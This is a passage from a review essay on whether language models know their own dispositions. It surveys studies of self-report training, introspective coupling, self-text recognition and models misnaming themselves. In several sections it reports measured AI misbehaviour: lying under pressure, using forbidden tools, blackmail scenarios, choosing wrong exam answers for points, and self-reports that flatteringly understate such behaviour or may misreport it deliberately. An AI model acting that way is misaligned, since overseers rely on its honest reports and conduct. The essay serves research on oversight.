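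A stable report can also have a higher error than an unstable one. Suppose the developer scores each forecast against single arguments, counting 1 if the model gives in and 0 if it doesn't. At the fixed point of 10%, the expected squared error is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If the model reported 0% instead, it would give in 5% of the time, and the expected squared error would be 0.05. Rewarding the model for accuracy on its new behaviour could therefore push it towards denying that it gives in, because the denial makes it give in less often, which makes its behaviour easier to predict.

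### Four models trained on their own records

Blandfort and Pawar measured this kind of drift in four models, using LoRA adapters and the labels described earlier: a rate over a family of questions, the difference between that rate and other models' average, or a property of a single reply. For the first two kinds of label, they took questions from 151 categories of yes-or-no questions that Anthropic had used a model to write. In some questions "Yes" affirms a behaviour, such as wanting more power, and in others "No" does. They calculated each model's "acquiescence gap", which is how much more often it affirms a behaviour when that means saying "Yes" than when it means saying "No". Models' rates of saying "Yes" are strongly correlated with each other, but their gaps barely are, so general knowledge of AI assistants helps little in predicting the gap.

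The table shows results for 40 categories absent from training, with rates as labels. The first three columns of figures show correlations between predicted and measured gaps, and drift is the size of the change in the measured gap. The published caption defines the second and third of these columns loosely, so the headings follow its most literal reading.

| Model | Before training | After training, against its new behaviour | After training, against its old behaviour | Drift |
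|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict their own gaps better. Scoring their predictions against the old behaviour or the new made almost no difference for DeepSeek and Gemma, which drifted least, but changed the score by about 0.1 for Qwen and 0.2 for Llama. DeepSeek drifted least but also predicted itself worst, so low drift does not by itself make a report accurate.

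Qwen's predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, as we would expect if it had simply learned the labels it was trained on. Llama's figures show the opposite, yet Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes "the model it *used to be*". They also write in a footnote that noisy measurements lowered Llama's score against its new behaviour. Both statements would fit if Llama's figures were swapped, so the figures may be printed in the wrong order. If they are correct as printed, Llama's predictions changed along with its behaviour, which would be a much more interesting result.

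### Subtracting the gain in predictability

Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found this on DiscrimEval, which tests whether a model's decisions about people vary with demographic details such as age. After training, the models' self-reports usually matched their behaviour better, but so did a forecast made only by averaging other models' behaviour. The trained models had mostly become more typical. The researchers therefore subtracted the forecast's improvement from the self-reports' improvement.

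| Model and label | Change in self-report's correlation | Change in other models' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rate | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Gemma, rate | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Qwen, rate | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek, rate | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |
| Llama, difference from other models | +0.135 | +0.027 | +0.108 |
| Gemma, difference from other models | +0.635 | +0.232 | +0.403 |
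| DeepSeek, difference from other models | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 |

Only Gemma's gains are large. DeepSeek's self-report hardly improved, and most of its +0.135 arises because the other models' average became a worse guide to its behaviour. The results for Llama and Qwen deserve little weight because both models' behaviour on DiscrimEval was too noisy to score reliably, and Blandfort and Pawar drop it for both models in their full set of results. When they trained Llama on properties of single replies instead, the difference was essentially zero.

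Even Gemma's improvement was narrow. With rate labels, the correlation for its self-reports about giving in to pushback fell from −0.11 to −0.34, so it became more wrong about which subjects it gives in on. Averaged over all the evaluations that the researchers could score, the correlation for self-reports rose only from 0.03 to 0.07 for Gemma, 0.06 to 0.08 for Llama and 0.02 to 0.06 for DeepSeek, and stayed at zero for Qwen. Labels that recorded the difference from other models raised the average slightly more, from 0.03 to 0.15 for Gemma and from 0.09 to 0.21 for Llama, but Gemma's average covers only four evaluations and Llama's only two.

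### Why single replies and rates come apart

Training on properties of single replies showed the opposite pattern. The table compares the models' accuracy on new questions about these properties with the average correlation between their self-reported and measured rates.

| Model | Accuracy on single replies | Correlation of self-reported rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
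| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Always giving the most common answer would score between 38% and 43% on the single replies, so all four trained models clearly learned something about their next reply. They learned almost nothing about their rates, and showing them the exact test questions did not help much. The correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.50 for Llama and fell for Gemma and DeepSeek.

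Blandfort and Pawar suggest, as an interpretation they did not test, that no single pass through the network represents a rate. A model's activations already contain information about its next reply, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. For a rate, training can at most teach the model to associate a certain family of questions with a certain number. This would explain why the gains stay within the families that training covered.

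They suggest several ways to test the idea. One is to show a model all the questions behind a rate at once and ask for the rate, then ask about each question separately and average the answers. If the model's difficulty is combining many cases, the second method should do better with the same information. Another is to fit a probe to an open model's activations to check whether they contain the rate at all.

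The planted preferences of Macbeth and the other characters cast doubt on the strongest version of this hypothesis. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported how much weight they gave each attribute across many choices, and training on half of the characters improved the reports for the other half. A decision weight also governs behaviour across many situations, but it may be easier to report than a rate of giving in. The model has to use the same weight every time it chooses for that character, whereas it can argue about chemistry without computing how often it gives in.

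### Explanations that follow a changed model

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on fixed records of its old behaviour can learn to describe its new behaviour instead. They used counterfactual questions, each about a single prompt. In their main task, Qwen3-8B answered an MMLU question that contained a hint such as "Hint: A", and then had to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The second task was about verdicts on personal conflicts posted on Reddit, and the third was about refusals. In both, the model had to say what it would do without a particular system prompt. In the refusal task, that prompt described the user, for example as a sex-education teacher.

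All the labels came from the original model. To stop the behaviour from moving too far, the researchers added a second term to the usual training loss:

−log p(label | question) + λ · KL( p₀(reply | prompt) ‖ p(reply | prompt) )

Here p₀ gives the original model's probabilities and p those of the model in training. The first term trains the model to give the recorded explanation. The second penalises it for answering ordinary prompts differently from the original model, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

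The model's behaviour still changed somewhat, and on some test questions the old and new behaviour required different explanations. In those cases, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for the hints, 82% for the Reddit verdicts and 63% for the refusals, although every label it was trained on described the old behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the explanations fit the original model better. The same coupling also appeared on the hint task in four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B.

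The new behaviour might have been easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the drifted model, using labels for the drifted model's behaviour. The copy's explanations were correct 78.5% of the time, the same rate the drifted model achieved when explaining the original. The drifted model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. This is a demanding form of cross-prediction, because the two models are closely related and the copy had labels for the behaviour it was explaining. The copy also drifted during training, and it explained its own behaviour better than the behaviour it was trained to explain.

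### Behaviour the labels never covered

Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen to behave in ways that no explanation label described. They wrote nonsense questions in the MMLU format, such as which label an invented "Lomar schema" gives to a "sorvian crystal specimen", with answers like "Tilmare-zi". Qwen could not have had settled answers to these questions before this training. They trained it on these answers and on explanations for the ordinary questions at the same time.

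On the nonsense questions from training, Qwen's explanations were right 90.5% of the time. On new nonsense questions, for which it had seen neither answers nor explanations, they were right 79.8% of the time. The hint always decided Qwen's answer on these new questions, so predicting that it mattered would be fairly easy. Naming the answer Qwen would give without the hint was harder, because those answers were close to random over the four options. A Qwen trained only on the explanations for ordinary questions predicted the other model's behaviour no better than chance.

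The results also held for more realistic training. In one test, the researchers added warm, empathetic conversations, which make models more sycophantic, to the training on hints. In another, they added direct refusals of harmful requests to the training on refusals. Both additions changed the model's behaviour on the tasks it had to explain. Its explanations fit the changed behaviour better than they fit the original behaviour, and better than explanations from a model without the extra training did. This is closer to what a developer would want from self-reports, since ordinary training changes a model for reasons unrelated to teaching it to describe itself. Similarly, after Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on Claude's replies, its predictions of its own behaviour partly followed the change.

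### How close the labels have to be

Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain its behaviour by reusing the computation that produces it. The penalty would help because it keeps the labels mostly true during training. With the penalty, the model's behaviour matched the original model's on about 86% of training examples, so reporting its current answers would usually reproduce the label. Without the penalty, the match fell to about 54%, so the model would reproduce the labels better by learning the original model's answers separately than by reporting its own.

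They tested this by replacing the labels at every step with new ones. A chosen share of the new labels agreed with the model's current behaviour, and the rest were randomly wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels agreed, but at 60% or less the explanations became inaccurate for both the old and the new behaviour. The trained model stayed about equally far from the original throughout, so coupling depended on how closely the model's behaviour matched the labels rather than on its distance from the original model.

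The 70% threshold does not hold in every experiment, however. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour while keeping its own behaviour close to the original Qwen's. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of examples, yet Qwen still explained itself better than it explained Llama. Its accuracy about itself was 69%, compared with 88% when it was trained on explanations of its own behaviour. The two experiments' results probably differ because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The relabelling experiment used a rate five times higher than the others, because even very noisy labels had little effect at the usual rate.

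Varying the learning rate also produced the clearest evidence against Guo and colleagues' account. A higher rate made the model drift much further from the behaviour in its labels, which should have weakened the coupling. But the advantage for the new behaviour grew as the rate rose and disappeared at the lowest rate, which they report as an open problem. Self-reports about both the old and the new behaviour became less accurate at higher rates, and the advantage grew only because accuracy about the old behaviour fell faster.

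Coupling also depended on the number of trainable weights. Guo and colleagues trained all of Qwen's weights in most experiments. When they used LoRA adapters on the hint task, coupling was absent up to rank 80, appeared at rank 96 and grew stronger up to rank 256. The behaviour also drifted with the smaller adapters, so the absence of coupling there wasn't just due to a lack of change in behaviour.

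### Evidence from inside the network

If a model's explanations reuse the computation behind its behaviour, changing that computation should change both. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, copying activations from one prompt into the network while it processed another. The two prompts contained the same hint, but removing it changed the model's answer to only one of them. For each layer and position, they separately measured how much the copied activations changed the answer and the explanation.

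Across these positions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original Qwen. Training evidently makes explanations and answers depend on many of the same parts of the network, and the penalty strengthens this overlap.

The explanation also includes the answer that the model would give without the hint, but the evidence for this part is weaker. The effects were correlated when the researchers copied activations between the prompts in one direction, but not in the other. The researchers cannot explain the asymmetry, and the measurements were noisier because the positions no longer lined up exactly.

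### Scoring reports against current behaviour

A developer can update the training target as the behaviour changes, instead of keeping the behaviour fixed. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) have the model describe its behaviour in one conversation and carry it out in another, then reward it when the two match. They can use the reward to change only the descriptions, only the behaviour, or both.

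In one task, they trained a model to produce flips of 100 named coins, with chances of heads between 10% and 90%, but told it the true chance for only 50 of them. For 40 others, they asked the model to state the chance of heads and scored its answer by the log-probability that chance gave to the model's own flips. If the model produced six heads in ten flips, an answer of 0.6 would score −6.7 and an answer of 0.9 would score −9.8, so the reward favours stating the rate at which the model produces heads.

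Before this training, the model's stated chances of heads for the 40 coins had an R² of −0.23 against its own flips, worse than giving every coin the average. Afterwards, R² was 0.65. On the ten remaining coins, which the reward had never covered, it was 0.64, about as good as the 0.62 from a model that had learned the true chances of the other 90. A model can therefore learn to report a rate, and the ability can carry over to new cases. However, the network has to compute the chance of heads for every flip, so a single pass may already contain the rate. Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesis allows a model to succeed in such a case.

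In a second task, Llama-3.1-8B wrote rules for when it would refuse requests. Pres and colleagues gave these rules to another model, which wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the rules were accurate. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after training that rewarded only better rules. When the reward changed only the behaviour, harmful requests from a standard test succeeded 0.5% of the time instead of 15%, but the rules still did not help another model predict refusals on borderline requests.

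Description and behaviour can also agree too easily. They agree perfectly if a model claims to refuse everything and does, or if it describes all its behaviour as "be safe" and judges itself by its own idea of safety. Pres and colleagues saw models shift towards such vague rules and added rewards and restrictions to prevent it. They also penalised changes in behaviour while training the rules, but behaviour still changed, with harmful requests succeeding somewhat less often afterwards.

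### Joining the two results

Blandfort and Pawar's results are not a failed replication of Guo and colleagues', because the two studies asked different kinds of question. Self-simulation suits questions about removing a hint, where the model can simulate a single reply. If its way of answering changes, the simulated reply changes too. The model has no single reply to simulate when asked how often it gives in across a whole subject, so it may keep reporting the rate it learned even after its behaviour changes.

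But the two studies trained their models differently. Blandfort and Pawar did not constrain behaviour to stay the same during training, and without that constraint Guo and colleagues' models also described their old behaviour better than their new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also used adapters, which produced coupling only at high ranks in Guo and colleagues' experiments. We therefore cannot tell whether models have difficulty tracking rates in general or only under Blandfort and Pawar's training. If Llama's figures on the acquiescence gap are correct as printed, Llama tracked a change in its rates without the constraint.

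An experiment could separate these explanations by drawing both kinds of label from the same arguments. Researchers would have Qwen3-8B defend correct MMLU answers against a simulated user. One set of labels would record whether the model abandoned each answer, and the other would record the share it abandoned in each subject. For each set, they would train one copy of the model with a penalty on changes in behaviour and one without. They would update all the weights to rule out adapter rank as a cause.

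At the same time, they would train every copy to be more agreeable only in some subjects, without labels for the change. Suppose the rate of giving in rises from 30% to 45% in history but stays at 30% in chemistry. A copy that had memorised its labels would report 30% for both. One that reported 45% for both might only have learned to describe itself as agreeable. Reports of 45% for history and 30% for chemistry would show that the copy's self-descriptions had changed with its behaviour. With 400 arguments per subject before and after training, a 15-point change would be more than four times the typical sampling error.

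If the copies trained on single answers followed the change and those trained on rates did not, even with the penalty, that would support Blandfort and Pawar's explanation. If the rate-trained copies followed it only with the penalty, unconstrained drift would better explain their weak results. Another copy, rewarded for matching its current rate as in Pres and colleagues' work, would show whether a model can learn from fresh measurements what it did not learn from fixed labels. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation of one behaviour costs $1 to $2, and they used 21,780 shorter, cheaper investigations to produce their explanation data for Qwen3-8B. Repeating that after every round of training would be expensive, so it matters whether a fixed set of labels can be enough.

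## What released models know about themselves

Most of the experiments so far trained models specifically to test them. Released models have also trained on text that models wrote. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Training data from the web also contains replies by many chatbots. For most released models, nobody outside the company can tell what share of the training text came from the model itself, an earlier version of it or a competitor's model.

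Even if developers published the share of training text written by models, it would not reveal that text's effect, because released models also differ in size, human-written data and the rewards used in training. Isolating the effect would require training the same model with and without its own outputs. Measurements of released models can still provide a rough check. If ordinary training on model-written text taught models a lot about their dispositions, they should predict their own behaviour better than they could from general knowledge of AI assistants alone.

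### Nine kinds of behaviour

The pushback figures for Llama come from a much larger study, in which Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model both without reasoning and with a little reasoning, for twelve entries in total.

The nine evaluations covered accuracy on MMLU, giving in to pushback, and choosing an exam answer that earns more points even though the model believes it is wrong. Others measured demographic bias, lying under pressure, and using a forbidden tool under pressure. Two used the same simulated airline job, one recording how often the model broke company policy and the other how often it passed the customer to a human. The last used fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die.

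Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting how a model's rates vary across the conditions of each evaluation, such as exam subjects. They chose each method's settings using some of the conditions, then scored the method once on the rest. The table shows the average correlations for the main methods.

| Information given | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
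|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
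| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody (a simple average) | +0.53 |

The model's predictions improved when it had more information, but not when it was asked about itself rather than about AI agents in general. When it was given the exact items, the difference between the two questions was small enough to be noise.

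The +0.35 figure averages the answers of several models, which removes random errors that remain in a single model's answers, so it doesn't show that any one model knows another better than that model knows itself. A fairer test is to score each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the others. The result was the same when the six smaller models predicted behaviour from measured records. The correlation was +0.24 when they used their own records and +0.25 when they used another model's record to predict that model.

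### What the noise ceiling allows

To estimate how far noise in the measured rates limits these correlations, Blandfort and Pawar simulated every measurement twice, using the measured rates and sample sizes, and calculated the correlation R between the two simulated sets. Both sets contain noise, whereas a perfect forecast contains none, so the ceiling is

√R

If R is 0.64, for example, the highest achievable correlation is 0.8, and a correlation of 0.24 is 30% of that ceiling. When the models could see the exact items, their predictions about themselves typically reached 27% of the ceiling. Using the average of other models' measured behaviour as the prediction reached 69%, so noise cannot explain most of the failure.

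Blandfort and Pawar excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. Six had measurements that were too noisy, and in the other nine the model did not show the behaviour in any test condition, so there were no differences to predict.

This second exclusion matters because "I would never do that" is sometimes true. In the forbidden-tool evaluation, every model reported a rate of zero. That was correct in all ten test conditions for GPT-5.5 at both reasoning settings and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. For the remaining entries, the measured rate was 42 percentage points higher on average. Because every model gave the same denial, a developer can't use it to tell the accurate models from the inaccurate ones. But a correlation does not reflect the accuracy of a model whose denial is true.

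### The flattering shift

Models often give different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, the rates they gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower (95% interval 11 to 19). When they could see the exact items, the difference was 9 points. For accuracy on MMLU, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher when given only a description. On demographic bias, where the measured difference isn't flattering in either direction, the two answers were about the same.

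Models' estimates for themselves are lower on average than their estimates for other AI systems, and the lower figure is sometimes closer to the truth. For choosing exam answers to gain marks, the models' self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, asking about AI agents in general removed much of the bias but did not make individual answers more accurate. Self-reports were 19 points too low on average and general estimates were 7 points too low, but the typical error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for general estimates.

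Part of the shift may come from how models interpret the question. When asked what they "would" do, they often state a rule, such as "I would not", which becomes a rate of exactly zero. They estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In a test with slightly different wordings, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents.

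The models denied misbehaviour more strongly when it was spelled out. When a description stated that the test would count wrong answers chosen for points, the average rate that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted for itself fell from 75% to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. The main analysis of this bias is exploratory because Blandfort and Pawar added it after seeing the test results, although they had predicted beforehand that self-reports would be too low.

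### Whether models hide what they know

A model might have accurate information about how often it behaves in a certain way but not report it when asked directly. Survey researchers use list experiments when respondents may be reluctant to admit to something. One group says how many items on a list apply to them, and another group does the same for a list that also contains the sensitive item. The difference between the two averages estimates how common the sensitive behaviour is without anyone having to admit to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four evaluations, and the estimates had zero correlation with measured behaviour.

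Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the questions in slang and added that models do this all the time. This gave a correlation of about +0.47 for Llama 4 Maverick on the forbidden tools, where it had previously denied everything. The same wording did not work for the other models. These results make it unlikely that models generally know the true answer when they deny the behavior, but Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

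### Larger models and other limits

Frontier models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate than those of smaller models. On the four evaluations suited to this comparison, the correlation for their self-reports was 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17. That range includes an improvement several times as large as the overall average of +0.04. Blandfort and Pawar had decided in advance to call any advantage negligible only if the top of the interval fell below 0.05. It did not, so they withdrew that claim. Across the twelve entries, models with higher MMLU scores tended to give somewhat better self-reports (r = +0.48), but with so few entries, a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance.

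The researchers ran the models between June and August 2026, with low-effort reasoning at most. The evaluations are public, so a model may have recognised a test and behaved better than it otherwise would. Each correlation also rests on only 7 to 33 conditions, which made some results unstable. On the conditions used to choose settings, models seemed to have an advantage in predicting their own use of forbidden tools and their own exam accuracy, but this advantage disappeared on the final test.

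One result could reflect a little self-knowledge. When a model was shown the exact items, its predictions added some information beyond other models' average behaviour (partial correlation +0.12). But the model may instead have detected something in the items that this average didn't capture.

### Preferences that do predict behaviour

Other studies have found much stronger links between what models say and what they do. Slama, Souly and colleagues (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026) asked five frontier models to choose between two donation recipients at a time, from a set of 72, and ranked the recipients from these choices. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two recipients to give money to. The ranking based on this advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the first.

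The models often declined to give this advice, and the software repeated the request up to 100 times. Getting advice took more attempts for recipients that a model preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. But preferences had little effect on how well the models performed tasks. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for the recipients they preferred, and one showed the opposite pattern. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. On longer tasks with tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though that test was too small to detect a weak one.

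The high correlations for advice are less surprising than they look, because asking a model which charity it prefers is almost the same as asking it which one a user should support. The refusals are better evidence because nobody had asked the models about refusing, but this also means that the models never predicted how often they would refuse. The study also did not check whether one model's preferences predicted another's behaviour equally well. If all five models prefer the same charities, any one model's ranking would predict the others' advice.

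Models' self-reports tend to match their behaviour less well when the behaviour is less like the question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated priorities with their choices in games that set their own payoff against other people's interests or the environment. The models favoured their own payoff more than their stated priorities predicted, so the stated priorities were again more flattering than the behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between preferences and behaviour. But *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of such gaps depends on how researchers ask the question, and it criticises the common practice of forcing a choice between two options.

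### More certain on its own text

Released models might learn little about themselves from text because they cannot tell which text is theirs. Suppose a model's training data contains transcripts of chatbots arguing with users. The model could learn how often each chatbot gives in, but this would improve its self-report only if it connected the right transcripts with itself. Fine-tuning can skip this step, since in the experiments with planted behaviour, changing the weights altered both the behaviour and the model's report of it.

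The transcripts would contain enough information to identify the model that produced them. *Forty Questions* (2026) compared one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color" from 94 models. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in a model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy

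H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. H is zero when the model is certain of the next token. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text, which is about the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens.

That comparison mixes authorship with the type of text. In a stricter test, five models from different companies answered the same 20 prompts, and the researchers measured each model's entropy on all the replies. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. This is much smaller than the three- to fourfold difference the paper's abstract reports between on-policy and off-policy text in general.

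Asvin G. and Lindsey tested versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3 from successive stages of training to find out when the effect appears. The base model's entropy was essentially the same on its own text as on other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on the model's own text when that text appeared as the assistant's reply, but higher when it appeared in a user's message or without chat formatting. The next stage, which trained the model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones, made entropy lower on its own text in all three formats. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened the gap.

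The two middle stages trained the model on text it had not just sampled, so training on other text is enough to produce the effect. Reinforcement learning does use the model's own outputs, but it came last and added further training, so something other than the use of those outputs might explain the wider gap after it. These results come from a single series of versions of one model.

The effect may not require any representation of who wrote the text. Let S be the surprise of a newly added token, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it, and let H′ be the entropy after that token. Across many contexts, the relative change in entropy roughly followed

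(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

with a positive a. When a model samples from its own probabilities, S equals H on average. Text from another source is usually more surprising, so it leaves the model less certain about what comes next. When the researchers shifted Llama's activations in the direction that represents high surprise, its entropy rose, which suggests that surprise is part of the cause.

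In chat format, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. On web text, β was near zero. This fits the finding that the chat format strengthens the effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey do not know how the model distinguishes its own text from other text.

### A separate mechanism for explicit reports

A model that becomes more certain on its own text might still be unable to report that it wrote the text. To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to "think of a food" and explain why it was interesting, but they started its reply with "Haggis is". After Llama finished the reply, they asked it whether someone else had written the opening. For the five topics where short openings worked reliably, the probability Llama gave to the correct answer ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

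The researchers then replaced the network's stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, so that the inserted opening matched the apparent plan. The probability that Llama reported an inserted opening fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse change made Llama report that replies it had written freely were not its own.

The replacement worked even after Llama had finished answering, so the model seems to compare its plan with the reply only when it has to give a verdict. When the researchers applied only the part of the replacement along the surprise and entropy directions, the verdict did not change, but the remaining part reproduced the full effect. Explicit detection therefore uses a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy.

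That mechanism detects when a reply is on a topic Llama hadn't planned, which is easier than recognising who wrote the reply. If another model had also written about the food Llama had planned to write about, its opening might have passed as Llama's own.

### Can a model pick out its own text?

Asking models directly which texts they wrote has given conflicting results. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 could often pick its own summary from a pair. When shown one summary at a time, it rarely labeled any as its own, including those it had written.

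*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models had almost no ability to identify which model wrote a text. Ten models read texts by all ten and picked the author of each from a list. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Between 94% and 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts, and at least half of the ten never named themselves. In its reasoning, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that it "isn't released yet".

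When asked simply whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82% accuracy on short texts and 72% on longer ones. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. Bai and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it associated good writing with GPT and Claude, and sometimes with Gemini.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in the tests. In experiments on up to 21 models, the models recognized their own text better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and their accuracy also varied with the kind of task the texts came from. The models tended to claim the better text as their own, so their accuracy depended on how strong the other author was. When both texts appeared in the user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points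 that the model was rated above the other author on Arena, a site where people vote on replies. Against stronger models, accuracy fell below 50%.

Differences in quality do not fully explain how well models recognise their own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would do this when compared with an equally rated model. In the same format, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly above it for 17. In the hardest format, where a model judged a single text presented as its own earlier reply, every estimate was within 5 points of chance. They did not control for length or correctness, and two models with the same overall rating may still differ in quality on a particular task. Some models probably recognise their own style to some degree, but not reliably enough to sort a mixed collection of transcripts.

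Training can improve a model's ability to recognize its own text, but it can also teach the model to claim another model's text. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by a Qwen model as its own. The training also changed its preferences. When it ranked replies from several models, it placed Qwen's 1.14 places higher on average than before.

### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

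A model's name is one of the simplest facts it could report about itself, and many models sometimes get it wrong. *Who do LLMs self-identify as?* tested 190 models with short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. The median model did so in under 1% of its answers, but a few did so often enough that 8% of all answers were wrong.

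Some of these errors are very consistent. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 models gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but spread them over more than a dozen identities. Claude Opus 4.8 made the mistake only in Chinese. An earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, used different prompts and also counted names in the models' reasoning. It found wrong names at rates of 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and 39% for Kimi K2.5.

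Models are even worse at naming their exact version. In *CAPTA* (2026), only 8% of self-reports from 25 models were exactly right, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash said it was GPT-4o-mini in all ten trials. A method that identifies a model by comparing its answers to five prompts with those of known models was right 91.7% of the time. The models' outputs therefore contain reliable information about their identity that is mostly missing from their self-reports. A developer may choose a version's name late in training, which would leave the model little chance to learn it.

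Training on another company's outputs is an obvious explanation for the wrong names. A model trained on Claude's replies can learn to repeat "I'm Claude", which is true only of Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. If the accusation is true, some of the training text for Moonshot's Kimi would have come directly from Claude.

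A wrong name does not prove this, however. Web text contains many conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, and a model may learn from them that an AI assistant usually has one of those names. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves, and argues that if two models have very different output distributions, one is not a direct copy of the other. Leading questions also produce errors. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini typically agreed when asked through its API whether it was Claude. Claude sometimes claims to be Qwen or DeepSeek.

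If a model had absorbed Claude's behaviour along with its name, the wrong name might still be useful evidence of how the model behaves. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* tested this with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, another Chinese model that users had seen identify as Claude. In the first run, on July 17, K3 called itself Claude unprompted in 4 of 10 answers. The study then compared K3's behaviour with and without the instruction "You are Claude".

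K3's behaviour barely changed. In scenarios that promised a reward for lying, it lied in about 1% of replies either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lied at a similar rate, but GPT-5.2's rate was also near zero, so the similarity is not specific to Claude. K3's style was clearly different from Sonnet's. Sonnet introduced honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of replies, compared with 11% for K3.

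GLM called itself GLM in all ten answers when nobody assigned it a name, but when told to be Claude, it lied in 22% of replies instead of 63% to 69%. Most of this drop was not specific to Claude, since any assistant identity, including GLM's own name, lowered the rate to between 20% and 40%. The instruction to be Claude also raised GLM's share of uncensored answers on topics sensitive in China from 17% to 85%, and a prompt that only placed its developer in the West raised it nearly as much. Unlike GLM, the model that called itself Claude unprompted did not change when told to be Claude.

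By July 20, K3 gave its correct name in all ten answers to the same question. The researchers suspect that Moonshot changed something on its servers. A hidden instruction could correct the name without further training. Training K3 on its own unaltered answers from July 17 probably would not correct it.

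## Using self-reports in oversight

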